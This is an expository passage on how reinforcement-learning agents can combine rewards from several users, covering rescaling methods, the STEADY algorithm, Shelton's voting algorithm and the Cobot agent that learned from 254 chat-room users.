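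The ratings in this theory are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which means that a person prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An agent that maximises average reward treats its users' ratings as utilities of this kind.

Peitler and Schlag give a simpler derivation that also explains why the weights are equal. They start from a result by the economist John Harsanyi. If the group's choices among lotteries are consistent in the same sense as each person's, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with weights that the result does not specify.

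The weights follow from a case in which each user has one option that is best for that user and worst for everybody else. A rule that doesn't depend on the names of the users or the options must rank these options equally. On a 0–1 scale, the value of each user's option to the group equals that user's weight, so the weights must be equal. Peitler and Schlag extend this result to other sets of options by requiring that adding comparable options change nothing. Their theorem needs at least 2n + 4 conceivable options for n users, or ten for Ana, Ben and Cho. They also observe that Dhillon and Mertens don't cover groups in which two people have identical or opposite preferences, as Ben and Cho do.

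*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) derives the same rule from trade-offs between people. Under relative utilitarianism, raising Ana's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst by 10 percentage points exactly makes up for lowering Ben's chance by 10 points. Anyone who finds that exchange fair has a reason to use range scaling, but someone who thinks Ana has more at stake than Ben does not, as in the earlier objection about cheap food and caviar.

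### The case for variance scaling

Range scaling uses only each user's highest and lowest ratings. Suppose one user rates 50 of 100 actions 1 and the other 50 actions 0. Another rates one action 1, one action 0, and the other 98 at 0.5. Both have a range of 1, but if the agent has to choose between two random actions, the first user's ratings differ by 1 in about half of all cases, while the second user rates both actions the same in 96% of cases, so the first user has far more influence on day-to-day decisions.

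In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object to range scaling for this reason. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but expect their arguments to apply to groups of people as well. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids all lying. Range scaling makes a lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so Sophie should not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

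One proposal is to give every theory, or every user, the same variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. This leads to the same choices as z-scores, because only differences between actions affect the choice. In the example with 100 actions, the standard deviations are 0.5 for the first user and 0.07 for the second. Once these are made equal, the gap between the second user's best and worst actions is about seven times the first user's gap. The second user gains influence on the rare choices that matter to them, but when the choice is between those two actions, they can outvote seven users like the first.

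Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call their goal "equal say" and give two mathematical arguments for it. The first treats a user's n ratings as a point in n-dimensional space. A user who rates everything equally lies on a diagonal line through this space and has no influence. The further a point is from that line, the more say the user has. The straight-line distance is

√((r₁ − m)² + … + (rₙ − m)²) = s√n,

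so for a fixed number of actions, equal distances mean equal standard deviations. Other ways of measuring distance give other answers. If distance is the largest single difference, the argument leads back to range scaling. If it is the sum of the absolute differences, users should have the same average distance from their median rating. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

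Their second argument is based on voting power. Suppose we give one user a tiny amount of extra weight without knowing what everyone else wants. The chance that this tips a choice between two actions is proportional to the gap between that user's ratings for them, and so is the benefit to the user if it does. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared. Averaging the squared gap over all pairs of actions gives twice the variance, so giving users equal expected benefit means equalising their variances. Counting only the chance of tipping the choice would mean equalising the average gap instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because both arguments support it.

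They also reject an alternative to range scaling, mentioned by Amartya Sen, that gives the worst option 0 and makes the values of all options add up to 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes a similar "unit-sum" assumption as standard in the computer-science literature on voting and allocation. With three options, someone who loves one and dislikes the other two equally gets values of 1, 0 and 0. Someone who dislikes one and likes the other two equally gets 0, ½ and ½. The two users' preferences mirror each other, but the first user's gap between best and worst is twice as large.

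### Scaling each situation separately

An agent faces many situations, so the designer also has to decide which set of options the formula covers. Scaling within each situation is easy, but it treats every decision as equally important to every user. Someone who cares a lot about the bedroom temperature and very little about the hall lights gets the same influence over both.

Rescaling separately in each situation can also make the agent's choices cyclic. Adapting an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, suppose 40 users rate actions A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2, 30 rate them 2, 0 and 1, and another 30 rate them 1, 2 and 0. When only two actions are available, both range scaling and z-scores reduce each user's ratings to one equal vote for the action they prefer. The agent then picks B over A by 70 votes to 30, C over B by 70 to 30, and A over C by 60 to 40. Scaling once over all situations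 avoids this, but the designer then has to know where each option falls among everything the agent might ever do.

The same choice arises in training language models. In a common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and their rewards are converted to z-scores within that batch. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this hides systematic differences between users, since some preferences are easier to satisfy and earn higher rewards throughout. Its method keeps a running average μ and standard deviation σ of all past rewards for each group of users with similar preferences, and rescales each reward r to (r − μ) / σ. A response then counts as good if its reward is higher than that group's average. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) similarly replaces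 a pooled average with baselines calibrated to each user, drawing on data from similar users.

Giving users the same range of rewards at each step doesn't guarantee them the same range of returns either. Suppose two users both give rewards between 0 and 1, but one user's favourite event can occur at every step and the other's only once in 100 steps. Over 100 steps without discounting, the first user's return can range from 0 to 100 and the second's only from 0 to 1. To scale returns instead of rewards, the software needs the best and worst return that each user could get. Finding them takes two extra rounds of training per user, one that maximises the user's return and one that minimises it.

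### STEADY

A fixed formula also doesn't separate praise from criticism. A 7 out of 10 from a generous user may be a complaint. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, developed an algorithm called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) that separates the two using the pattern of each user's ratings.

To study how consistent people are, they first recruited 90 workers on Mechanical Turk to judge a robot arm trying to press a button. Half could answer only "good" or "bad", and the other half gave scores from 0 to 10. Each person rated 200 three-second clips, without being told that the second hundred repeated the first.

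| | Good or bad | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 76.3% | 25.2% |
| Within 1 point | | 58.2% |
| Within 2 points | | 77.7% |
| People whose answers changed significantly between sessions | 15 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Share of other users whose answers differed significantly, on average | 58.1% | 84.4% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as yes/no answers if one tolerates small mismatches. Chance explains part of this agreement. Two random scores from 0 to 10 would fall within 2 points of each other 40% of the time, and two random yes/no answers would match 50% of the time. Both groups took about 30 minutes to give their feedback. Users differed greatly even though they all saw the same clips, so different samples of behaviour cannot explain the differences.

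STEADY sorts each user's scores into a positive and a negative pile, as follows.

1. It puts each of the first 20 scores in the positive pile if it is above the user's average, and in the negative pile otherwise.
2. It tries each new score in both piles and keeps it where it makes the piles more different. The measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one would have to move the scores in one pile to turn it into the other.
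3. It gives the score a weight. Let a be the share of the pile that lies between the two piles' averages, and b the share between the pile's own average and the new score. The weight is 1 + a + b if the score lies on the side away from the other pile, and 1 − a + b if it lies on the near side.
4. If the score is within three standard deviations of both piles' averages, STEADY moves the lowest positive score to the negative pile and the highest negative score to the positive one, unless the new score is itself one of these.
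5. It passes on the weight as a reward, with a plus or minus sign depending on the pile.

With a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, for example, a score gets a weight of 1.7 on the far side and 0.9 on the near side. Oddly, a score on the near side gains weight as it moves closer to the opposite pile, where one would expect its label to be more doubtful. Multiplying all of a user's scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the result, so STEADY cancels both slope and offset.

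To test STEADY, Yu and colleagues used the recorded feedback to train robots with TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict a trainer's rewards. They trained a separate model on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. They measured success with a programmed reward, under which a run could earn between −50 and 14. On average, models trained with STEADY earned 4.22 more than those trained on good/bad answers and 5.12 more than those trained on raw scores minus 5. They earned 4.99 more than models trained by counting every score above 5 as positive, and 6.07 more than models trained by counting a score as positive if it exceeded the average of the user's last 20 scores.

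All these differences were statistically significant, but the comparison didn't include range scaling or z-scores. Every model also learned from only one person, so the experiment didn't test whether STEADY makes it safe to add different people's feedback together.

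## Separate preference models joined by votes: Shelton's algorithm

*Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000) presents an algorithm that works out what each user prefers from that user's rewards alone, then gives every user an equal number of votes on how the agent behaves. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to compare rewards between users, whereas rescaling is meant to make them comparable so that the agent can add them.

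Shelton's main example is a home-entertainment system that picks television programmes for whoever is in the room. The system could use the number of people watching as its reward, but a reward of 2 doesn't show which two people are watching, and the audience changes. Shelton then supposes that each resident has a dial for rewarding the system. One resident may give rewards twice as large as another's, but Shelton thinks this should not give them twice the control. He also expects residents who know they are training the system to try all kinds of reward strategies to steer it.

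The sources of reward can also be goals, such as profit and risk in managing a portfolio, instead of people. Keeping the sources separate lets a designer change their weights later without retraining the agent.

### Effort and votes

The agent in Shelton's paper has no memory. When it observes a situation x, it picks action a with probability π(x, a). A user's return is the average reward per step over a run that never ends, so a user's offset has no effect on which policy is best for them. The agent also knows which users are present, and an absent user's reward is always zero.

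Each user has a fixed amount of influence to spread over all situations. The effort αᵤ(x) is the share that user u spends on situation x, and the vote vᵤ(x, a) is the share of that effort that goes to action a. The policy is the average of the votes, weighted by effort:

π(x, a) = Σᵤ αᵤ(x) vᵤ(x, a) / Σᵤ αᵤ(x).

Suppose one user puts 0.6 of their effort into a situation and votes only for action A, while another puts in 0.2 and votes only for B. The agent then picks A with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The second user has more effort left for other situations.

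In Shelton's method, each user's efforts must be nonnegative and add up to 1 over all situations, and the votes within each situation must also be nonnegative and add up to 1. These limits replace interpersonal comparability, so nobody has to decide whether one user's gain is bigger than another's loss, but the designer must accept that equal control is fair.

### Why the agent can't just learn the votes

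If each user's rewards trained that user's votes directly, a user could shift the average by pushing their vote away from their real preference. Shelton shows this with an example that has one situation, two actions and two users. The first user wants only action 1, and the second wants an equal mix of both. The first user's vote becomes (1, 0). The second user can then reward the agent until their own vote becomes (0, 1), which brings the average to the (0.5, 0.5) they want.

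When the first user leaves the room, only the second user's vote of (0, 1) remains, so the agent always takes action 2, although the second user wants an equal mix. The learned vote was a reaction to the first user's vote and doesn't describe what the second user likes.

The example also shows that users with equal control may not be equally satisfied. While both users are present, the second gets exactly the policy they want, and the first gets the favoured action only half the time. Shelton says that whether this is the right result depends on how one defines the problem.

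### Modelling each user's preferences

Shelton's solution is to store a model of each user's preferences and calculate the votes from it whenever the audience changes.

| Symbol | Meaning | Adds up to 1 over | When another user leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| βᵤ(x) | How important situation x is to user u | Situations | Stays the same |
| pᵤ(x, a) | How often user u would like action a in situation x | Actions | Stays the same |
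| αᵤ(x) | Effort that user u spends on situation x | Situations | The agent recalculates it |
| vᵤ(x, a) | Share of that effort that goes to action a | Actions | The agent recalculates it |

The model assumes that a user's return falls as the agent's policy moves away from the one the user prefers. It measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

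KLᵤ(x) = Σₐ pᵤ(x, a) log( pᵤ(x, a) / π(x, a) ).

The divergence is 0 when the two policies match and positive otherwise. For a user who wants an equal mix of two actions, it is 0.14 if the agent splits them 75 to 25, and 0.83 if the split is 95 to 5. The estimated return is

R̂ᵤ = bᵤ − kᵤ Σₓ βᵤ(x) KLᵤ(x), with kᵤ ≥ 0.

Here bᵤ is the user's offset and kᵤ is the slope. The electronic text of the paper has no minus sign in this equation, but the rest of the argument requires one. With a plus sign, the estimated return would be lowest when the agent did exactly what the user preferred. Shelton later says that maximising the return is the same as minimising the weighted divergence, and that a lone user gets the policy π = p. Both statements are true only with the minus sign.

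This formula is convenient because it turns the estimation into an ordinary regression. Writing out the logarithm gives

R̂ᵤ = constant + Σₓ Σₐ wᵤ(x, a) log π(x, a), where wᵤ(x, a) = kᵤ βᵤ(x) pᵤ(x, a).

The agent tries out many policies and records each user's average reward under each. It then fits the constant and the weights w to these averages by least squares, with no weight allowed below zero. The weights determine the slope k, the importance of each situation and how often the user would like each action taken there. Suppose a user's weights for actions A and B are 3 and 1 in one situation, and 0 and 1 in another. They add up to 5, so k is 5. The first situation has an importance of 4/5 and the second 1/5. The user would like A 75% of the time in the first situation and never in the second.

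### From preferences to votes

The agent now has to choose each user's efforts and votes. The best vote for one user depends on how everyone else votes, so Shelton treats the problem as a game in which the users are the players and the agent chooses every player's move, using its estimates of their returns. The agent looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which no user could get a higher return by changing only their own.

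A user's best response is the choice of efforts and votes that gives that user the highest estimated return while the others' votes stay fixed. If efforts are fixed too, the best vote would bring the policy exactly to the user's preferred one:

vᵤ(x, a) = [ pᵤ(x, a) × (everyone's total effort on x) − (effort the others put behind a) ] / αᵤ(x).

In the example with two users, the second user's vote for action 1 is (0.5 × 2 − 1) / 1 = 0 and for action 2 is (0.5 × 2 − 0) / 1 = 1, so the vote is again (0, 1). Often a user doesn't have enough influence to reach their preferred policy, and the formula then gives negative votes for actions that others support too strongly. Shelton sets these to zero and scales the remaining votes to add up to 1.

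This shortcut gives the exact best response with two actions but not always with more. Suppose a user wants three actions taken 20%, 50% and 30% of the time, and one other user with the same effort votes 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The formula gives −0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, which the shortcut turns into 0, 0.57 and 0.43, but the vote that minimises the divergence is 0, 0.55 and 0.45.

Shelton found no such formula for efforts, so the algorithm adjusts them in small steps in whichever direction improves the user's estimated return, and recalculates the votes after each step. The process usually settles within a few tens of steps.

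To find an equilibrium, the algorithm starts with every user's effort equal to β and every vote equal to p. It calculates everyone's best response, switches all users to their new votes at the same time, and repeats. Users who all react at once can overshoot, so if the changes grow from one round to the next, the algorithm moves only halfway to the new votes.

In each learning epoch, the agent calculates the equilibrium policy from its current estimates, follows it for a fixed number of steps, and adds each user's average reward to the regression data. With probability ε, it follows a randomly chosen policy instead, so that it keeps exploring.

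### Delivering cargo to three users

Shelton tested the algorithm in two simulated environments, using programmed rewards instead of human users. In the first, an agent picks up cargo at one location and can deliver it to three others. At a central junction, it chooses which of the four locations to visit. Each of the three delivery points has its own simulated user, who gives a reward of 1 for a delivery there and 0 at all other times. The agent can't observe whether it is carrying cargo, so its best policy at the junction is to choose at random with suitable probabilities.

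The simulation ran for 300 epochs of 200 steps, with ε falling from 0.5 to 0.1. The algorithm correctly learned that only the junction matters and that each user wants the agent to split its visits equally between the loading point and their own delivery point. In equilibrium, each user voted mostly for their own delivery point to counter the others' votes, and the agent visited all four locations about equally often. When Shelton removed one user, the agent switched to a new policy without further learning, because it could recalculate the equilibrium from the remaining users' preferences.

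This solution is fair but inefficient. Suppose every visit takes the same amount of time. A user gets a delivery when the agent visits the loading point and then goes straight to that user's delivery point, so the chance of a delivery to that user on any visit is the probability of visiting the loading point times the probability of visiting the delivery point.

| Policy at the junction | Loading point | Each delivery point | Deliveries per user in 100 visits |
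|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with exact best responses | 25% | 25% | 6.3 |
| Equilibrium with Shelton's shortcut for negative votes | 35% | 22% | 7.6 |
| Loading on half of all visits | 50% | 17% | 8.3 |

All three users would prefer the last policy, but it isn't an equilibrium. Loading helps everybody, while a visit to a delivery point helps only one user, so each user does better by leaving more of the loading votes to the others. An agent that maximised the sum of rewards would load on half of its visits, as in the last row, but the sum would be the same if it made all 25 deliveries to one user.

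### Two users and two loops

The second environment has 15 locations arranged as two loops that share location 5. From there, the agent can go left through locations 4, 3 and 2 to location 1, or right through 6, 7 and 8 to location 9. Both ends work as one-way doors, so after going through one, the agent has to return to location 5 by a lower path. One user gives a reward when the agent enters location 1, and the other when it enters location 9. One move in ten goes in the opposite direction from the agent's choice.

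Shelton ran this simulation for 1,000 epochs of 100 steps, with ε falling from 0.5 to 0.015. The users disagreed about which way the agent should go along the upper path but agreed that it should head back to location 5 on the lower one. Each user cared mainly about their own side. Both therefore spent most of their effort on location 5, where they disagreed and both cared about the result. The agent learned to pick a direction at random there and then complete that loop quickly.

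Averaging the two users' preferred policies would work much worse. All along the upper path, one user wants to go left and the other right, so the agent would choose at random at every step and spend most of its time wandering near location 5. From there, it would need 16 steps on average to reach either door, while an agent that picks a direction at location 5 and always tries to keep to it needs about 4.7. The agent does better when users can concentrate their effort, because each can then control the side they care about.

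Adding up the rewards also gives the agent no reason to serve the second user, because it earns the same total by always using one loop as by using both. Shelton concludes that it is hard to think of any single reward signal that would lead to his algorithm's solution and also adapt automatically when a user leaves.

Both simulations needed a lot of feedback because each epoch adds only one average per user to the regression. In the second environment, each user's model has 30 weights and a constant, so determining them all requires at least 31 different policies. At three seconds per step, the full 100,000 steps would take a person more than 80 hours. In separate work, Shelton and his colleagues studied rewards from real people with the chat-room agent Cobot.

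### Which differences in scale disappear

The algorithm fully cancels differences in slope and offset. Doubling all of a user's rewards doubles every weight in the regression, and therefore k, but leaves β and p unchanged. Adding a constant to the rewards changes only the regression's constant term. Since the agent calculates votes from β and p alone, neither change affects the policy. A user who responds to a random tenth of all actions has the same influence as one who responds to all of them, although their return is harder to estimate.

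As with range scaling, an almost indifferent user therefore gets as much control as one with strong feelings. If a user's returns hardly vary between policies, errors in the data may largely determine β and p, but the agent still gives that user a full set of votes. For a completely indifferent user, all the weights are zero and the formulas for β and p divide by zero.

Shelton promises more than this in the introduction, saying that rewards are also incomparable under "any other monotonic transforms of the returns", meaning changes that preserve the order of a user's returns, and that the algorithm will overcome these difficulties. The voting game does achieve this if the agent knows the true returns, because a user's best response is the vote with the highest return, and that vote stays the highest after any such change. *ARMS* (2026) proves a similar result for groups of learning agents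 in deterministic environments. If two reward functions rank all possible runs in the same order for each agent, they lead to the same best responses and therefore the same Nash equilibria.

Shelton's agent, however, has to estimate the true returns. It uses a formula that assumes a particular shape, and uneven stretching changes the estimates. Suppose a single user has seen three policies, which take action A 20%, 50% and 80% of the time.

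| | 20% A | 50% A | 80% A | Fitted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original returns | 0 | 10 | 5 | 55% |
| Doubled, plus 3 | 3 | 23 | 13 | 55% |
| Same order, stretched unevenly | 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 65% |

The user ranks the three policies identically in every row, but the agent would take A 55% of the time in the first two rows and 65% in the third. Shelton's claim therefore holds for voting with known returns, but not for the algorithm he tested. Alamdari and colleagues' volume-based ranking of policies avoids this problem because it uses only the order in which each user ranks the policies.

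Even a perfect estimate of returns would not help if a user stretches individual rewards unevenly. If Ben's true rewards for actions A, B and C were −1, 0.1 and 1, but he reported −1, −0.5 and 1, the agent would wrongly conclude that he prefers a coin toss between A and C to always getting B.

### Whether lying pays

Shelton also writes that, because the agent chooses each user's best vote, no user "could do better by 'lying' about its true reward function". This is true in the simplest case, with two users, one situation and two actions. The equilibrium share of action A is then the middle of three numbers: the share the first user wants, the share the second wants, and 50%. If they want 60% and 80%, the agent takes A 60% of the time. The first user gets the share they want, and the second can't gain by exaggerating because their entire vote already goes to A.

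But a Nash equilibrium only guarantees that users can't gain by changing their own votes while everyone else's votes stay the same. In this system, users report rewards, and the agent calculates everyone's votes from those reports. If one user reports falsely, the agent changes its beliefs about that user and then recalculates the other users' best responses too.

Suppose Dee and Eli share a television. Dee wants drama in the evening and doesn't care about the afternoon. Eli wants sport equally in the afternoon and evening. If they give honest rewards, Eli can control the afternoon with very little effort because nobody opposes him. Both can put almost all their effort into the evening, when each gets their programme half the time.

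Dee now rewards afternoon drama as well, so that the agent rates the afternoon's importance to her as 0.1 and the evening's as 0.9. Eli's best response is to defend the afternoon.

| | Honest rewards | Dee pretends to care about afternoons |
|---|---|---|
| Dee's effort on the afternoon | 0% | 15% |
| Eli's effort on the afternoon | Almost 0% | 35% |
| Sport in the afternoon | 100% | 70% |
| Drama in the evening | 50% | 57% |

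Dee wastes some effort on the afternoon, but Eli loses more, so she gains in the evening, which is all she cares about. The new votes are a Nash equilibrium for the preferences the agent believes its users have, but not for Dee's true preferences, since she would rather move all her effort to the evening. But if she reported that honestly, Eli's effort would move back too. Shelton's rule stops Dee from gaining power by multiplying all her rewards by 100, but it doesn't stop her from misleading the agent about what she wants. Voting theory has more general results about this kind of manipulation.

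### Finding an equilibrium

Shelton reports that both simulations consistently settled on the same solution, but he doesn't prove that the algorithm always reaches an equilibrium or that there is only one. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) reports trouble with a similar method. Its agent is unsure which moral theory is right, and the theories, like users, may have scales that can't be compared.

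Its "Nash voting" gives each theory the same voting budget, and larger votes use up more of it. If a theory's votes would exceed its remaining budget, the software shrinks them to fit, and the theory has no votes for the rest of the episode. The software also multiplies each theory's votes by the probability the agent assigns to that theory. A similar multiplier could give some users more influence than others.

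Under this system, the budget covers a sequence of steps, so voting on a situation that occurs ten times uses more of the budget than voting on one that occurs once. Shelton's users set their effort once per situation, however often it comes up. Nash voting also trains one learner per theory instead of using a fitted formula for returns, and each learner adjusts its votes as the others change theirs. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* reports that reaching a stable equilibrium this way was often difficult and may be impossible in some cases. It also speculates, without proof, that Nash voting can choose a result when another is better for every theory, as Shelton's method does in the cargo example.

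### Agents with memory

Shelton stresses that the formula for estimating returns limits the algorithm. The estimated return has one peak and falls off around it, so the formula works well when a user has a single best policy. It is less suited to tasks with several equally good policies that differ a lot from each other.

Shelton's example is a cargo agent with one bit of memory. The agent could use 1 to mean it is carrying cargo and 0 to mean it isn't, or the reverse. Both codes work perfectly, but a policy halfway between them uses each value half the time for each meaning, so the bit carries no information. A formula with one peak can't represent two good policies with a bad one between them. Shelton suggests more complex models of each user's preferences as the most important improvement.

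He soon developed a way to estimate returns without assuming such a shape. *Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling*, a technical report from March 2001, estimates how well a new policy would do from runs that the agent recorded under other policies. Each run gets the weight

w = [π_new(x₁, a₁) / π_old(x₁, a₁)] × [π_new(x₂, a₂) / π_old(x₂, a₂)] × …,

and the estimated return is the weighted average of the recorded returns. If the old policy took action A half the time and the new one would take it 90% of the time, a run in which the agent took A twice has a weight of (0.9 / 0.5)² = 3.24. The method needs no model of the environment, because the environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out.

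Shelton found that these estimates are biased but vary little, and that the bias often doesn't matter for comparing two policies. He extended the method to agents with memory. In his tests, a simple search using the method needed about a tenth as many trials as REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm.

His doctoral thesis, *Importance Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Objectives* (2001), used this method to estimate every policy's return for each objective, so that an agent could change the balance between objectives as it went along. The thesis applied the method to an automated market-maker, a single agent with competing objectives that offers to buy and sell in an electronic market. If the objectives were instead different users' returns, such estimates could replace the KL formula in the voting game, which would remove the cause of the error with unevenly stretched returns.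 Dee could still gain by lying, because better estimates of her reported rewards don't reveal her true preferences.

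## Cobot: one agent trained by 254 users

In 2000, Shelton and four colleagues let a program called Cobot learn from real people in an online chat community who, unlike his simulated users, could get bored or change their minds. Over five months, 254 of them rewarded or punished it. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Cobot as the first software agent to learn from both human reward and punishment.

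### The chat room

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot's setting, LambdaMOO, a virtual mansion made entirely of text that had 4,836 active accounts at the time. People in the same room talk by typing and use commands called verbs to make gestures such as hugging or comforting someone. Cobot connected like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between 5 and 20 people.

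Cobot had been there since September 1999. It kept statistics on who interacted with whom, answered questions about these statistics and made basic conversation, but it never spoke first. The researchers developed a new version that also acted unprompted and learned from users which actions they liked. They tried it in a private room with a few friendly users, partly to find out how often it could speak without annoying people. They launched it on 10 May 2000 and logged everything it did until 10 October.

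Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions.

| Kind of action | Versions | What Cobot did |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | Nothing |
| Topic starter | 4 | Said it wanted to discuss sports or politics, or quoted a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe* |
| Roll call | 2 | Took a noun or a verb phrase from recent conversation and invited others to join in |
| Social commentary | 1 | Remarked on the state of the room, for instance that it was quiet |
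| Introduction | 1 | Introduced two users who had not yet interacted in front of it |

Roll calls were a popular word game in LambdaMOO. Someone tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky would announce a "tired of Lewinsky" roll call, and everyone who felt the same would answer.

Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, which sent Cobot a positive or a negative number. The software also counted some ordinary gestures, for example treating a hug as a reward and a spank as a punishment, because people had been using them on Cobot long before it could learn. These implicit signals had smaller values than the explicit commands. If a user responded to the same action several times, the software added up the numbers.

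The software credited all feedback to Cobot's latest unprompted action. But Cobot also chatted and answered questions, so a user who hugged it for a funny reply could unknowingly reward a remark about politics from two minutes earlier. Isbell and colleagues count such mistakes as noise.

### A separate learner for each user

Each user had their own learner, whose inputs represented the situation from that user's point of view. They included how active the user was, how many of their usual companions were present, which gestures people had recently made, which room Cobot was in and whether anyone had just held a roll call. Another input was always 1 while the user was present. The learner stored a weight for each combination of input and action, and a positive weight made the action more likely. All weights started at 0, so Cobot's policy for a new user gave each of the nine actions the same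 probability, 11%.

The researchers could have trained one learner on everybody's feedback, but Isbell and colleagues give three reasons for not doing so.

1. People have different tastes, so Cobot had to take account of who was in the room. A single learner with a list of those present among its inputs would have had to discover for itself that this list mattered more than the other inputs.
2. Cobot had to learn quickly, since users would stop giving feedback if it seemed to have no effect. Roughly 250 people can be present or absent in about 10⁷⁵ combinations. A learner with one weight per input and action would not need to try them all, but it would still have had some 250 extra inputs to learn about from fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month.
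3. The researchers expected a few users to give far more feedback than the rest, and they didn't want those users to control Cobot.

Cobot chose each action using a mixture of the policies for the users who were present. Isbell and colleagues cite Shelton's paper for how Cobot learned and combined these policies. But Shelton's algorithm fits each user's preferences by regression, while Cobot's learners used a policy gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that should raise the reward. It is therefore unclear how much of Shelton's voting game Cobot used.

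This matters less for Cobot than for the agent with two loops, which wandered back and forth when it averaged two users' policies. If Cobot takes a roll call and then makes a remark about sports, it can please both the user who wanted the roll call and the one who wanted sports, because neither action depends much on the one before.

### Who gave the feedback

Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions during the experiment, and about one in 20 of them (3,171) drew at least one reward or punishment. Of the 254 users who gave this feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and only 15 did so 50 times or more. One of these 15, whom the researchers call User M, responded to 594 actions, or 19% of those that drew feedback. Another, User S, responded to 69.

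| | User M | User S |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback events | 594 | 69 |
| Total size of all rewards and punishments, ignoring sign | 607.63 | 105.93 |
| Average size per event | 1.02 | 1.54 |
| Favourite kind of action | Roll calls | Social commentary |
| Probability of that kind in the learned policy | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Entropy of the learned policy | 0.03 | 1.93 |

User S's average event was 50% larger than User M's, even though both had the same verbs. The figures don't show why. User S may have repeated the reward command more often, or User M may have used more of the weaker gestures.

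Rescaling would not have stopped User M from dominating a shared learner. Before rescaling, User M gave 5.7 times as much total feedback as User S. Dividing each user's rewards by their average size would have raised that ratio to 8.6, because User M's advantage came from responding more often, and rescaling would have removed the effect of User S's larger rewards, which partly offset that advantage.

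Shelton cites the Cobot experiment to support his warning about strategic rewards. The experiment's reports describe users who were inconsistent or did not understand what their rewards did, but give no count of users who deliberately misreported what they liked.

### What Cobot learned about its users

For most of the 254 users, the learned policy still chose almost evenly among the nine actions. Isbell and colleagues say this is likely because most people gave too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and some may not have had one. Since every weight started at 0, both cases look the same in the results.

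The entropy in the last row of the table measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. If pₐ is the probability of action a, the entropy is

H = −Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ.

The entropy is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and ln 9, or about 2.2, for an even choice among nine. User S's entropy of 1.93 matches an even choice among about seven actions, so the policy leaned towards social commentary and was otherwise fairly even. For User M, whose entropy was 0.03, nearly all of the 0.99 probability must have gone to one of the two versions of the roll call, because an even split between them would give at least 0.69.

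To check whether these policies matched the users' feedback, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, ranked the nine actions by the user's average reward and again by their probability in the learned policy. They report near-perfect agreement for User M and very strong agreement for User S. But they explain that their measure lets actions with nearly equal values swap places to improve the match. Seven or eight of User M's nine actions had probabilities close to zero, so their order could hardly lower the measured agreement. The result mainly confirms that Cobot had found the user's favourite action. The test also used the same feedback that trained the policy, which makes it easier than predicting new feedback.

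The researchers also compared Cobot's behaviour while each of the two users was present with its behaviour over the whole experiment. It shifted clearly towards each user's preferences when that user was there. User M would have had less influence in a larger group. If Cobot weighted everyone present equally, and the others all had even policies, User M's favourite roll call would have come up 29% of the time in a room of five and 16% in a room of 20, compared with 11% in User M's absence.

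Such a mixture stops one enthusiast from taking control of Cobot, but it also treats people with no known preference as if they wanted Cobot to act at random. Leaving them out until they had given more feedback would have made Cobot more responsive to its regular trainers, but it would also have given those trainers more control.

Separate learners don't fully cancel the effect of frequent feedback either. In an equal mixture of just these two users' policies, User M's favourite would come up about 53% of the time and User S's about 19%, because User M's policy is much more sharply peaked. User S may have had milder tastes, but also gave Cobot far less feedback to learn from, and the two explanations call for different treatment. Larger rewards can have a similar effect to more frequent feedback, since the standard policy gradient method takes bigger steps when rewards are bigger.

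A few users' preferences also depended on the situation. The researchers looked for such cases by comparing each input's weights with those for the input that was always 1, which represent the user's general preferences. User O's weights for recent roll calls pointed 40 degrees away from their general preferences, and this user seemed to dislike roll calls when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its own room, where it was usually alone, and trained it to behave differently there. The researchers say these patterns fit what they saw of the users, but call that evidence anecdotal.

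### Why the average reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, though an agent's average reward usually rises as it learns. Isbell and colleagues argue that users were not becoming less satisfied and offer two explanations for the decline.

One is that tastes change. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, and the researchers had seen many features that delighted users at first and annoyed them later. By the time an agent learns to repeat a popular joke, the joke may no longer be popular.

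The other is that satisfied users stop responding. Suppose a user gives +1 to 10 of Cobot's first 100 actions, but to only 2 of the next 100 because it now behaves well. The average reward per action drops from 0.10 over the first 100 actions to 0.06 over all 200, although the user likes the later behaviour better. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even as Cobot's behaviour in their presence moved towards what they had rewarded.

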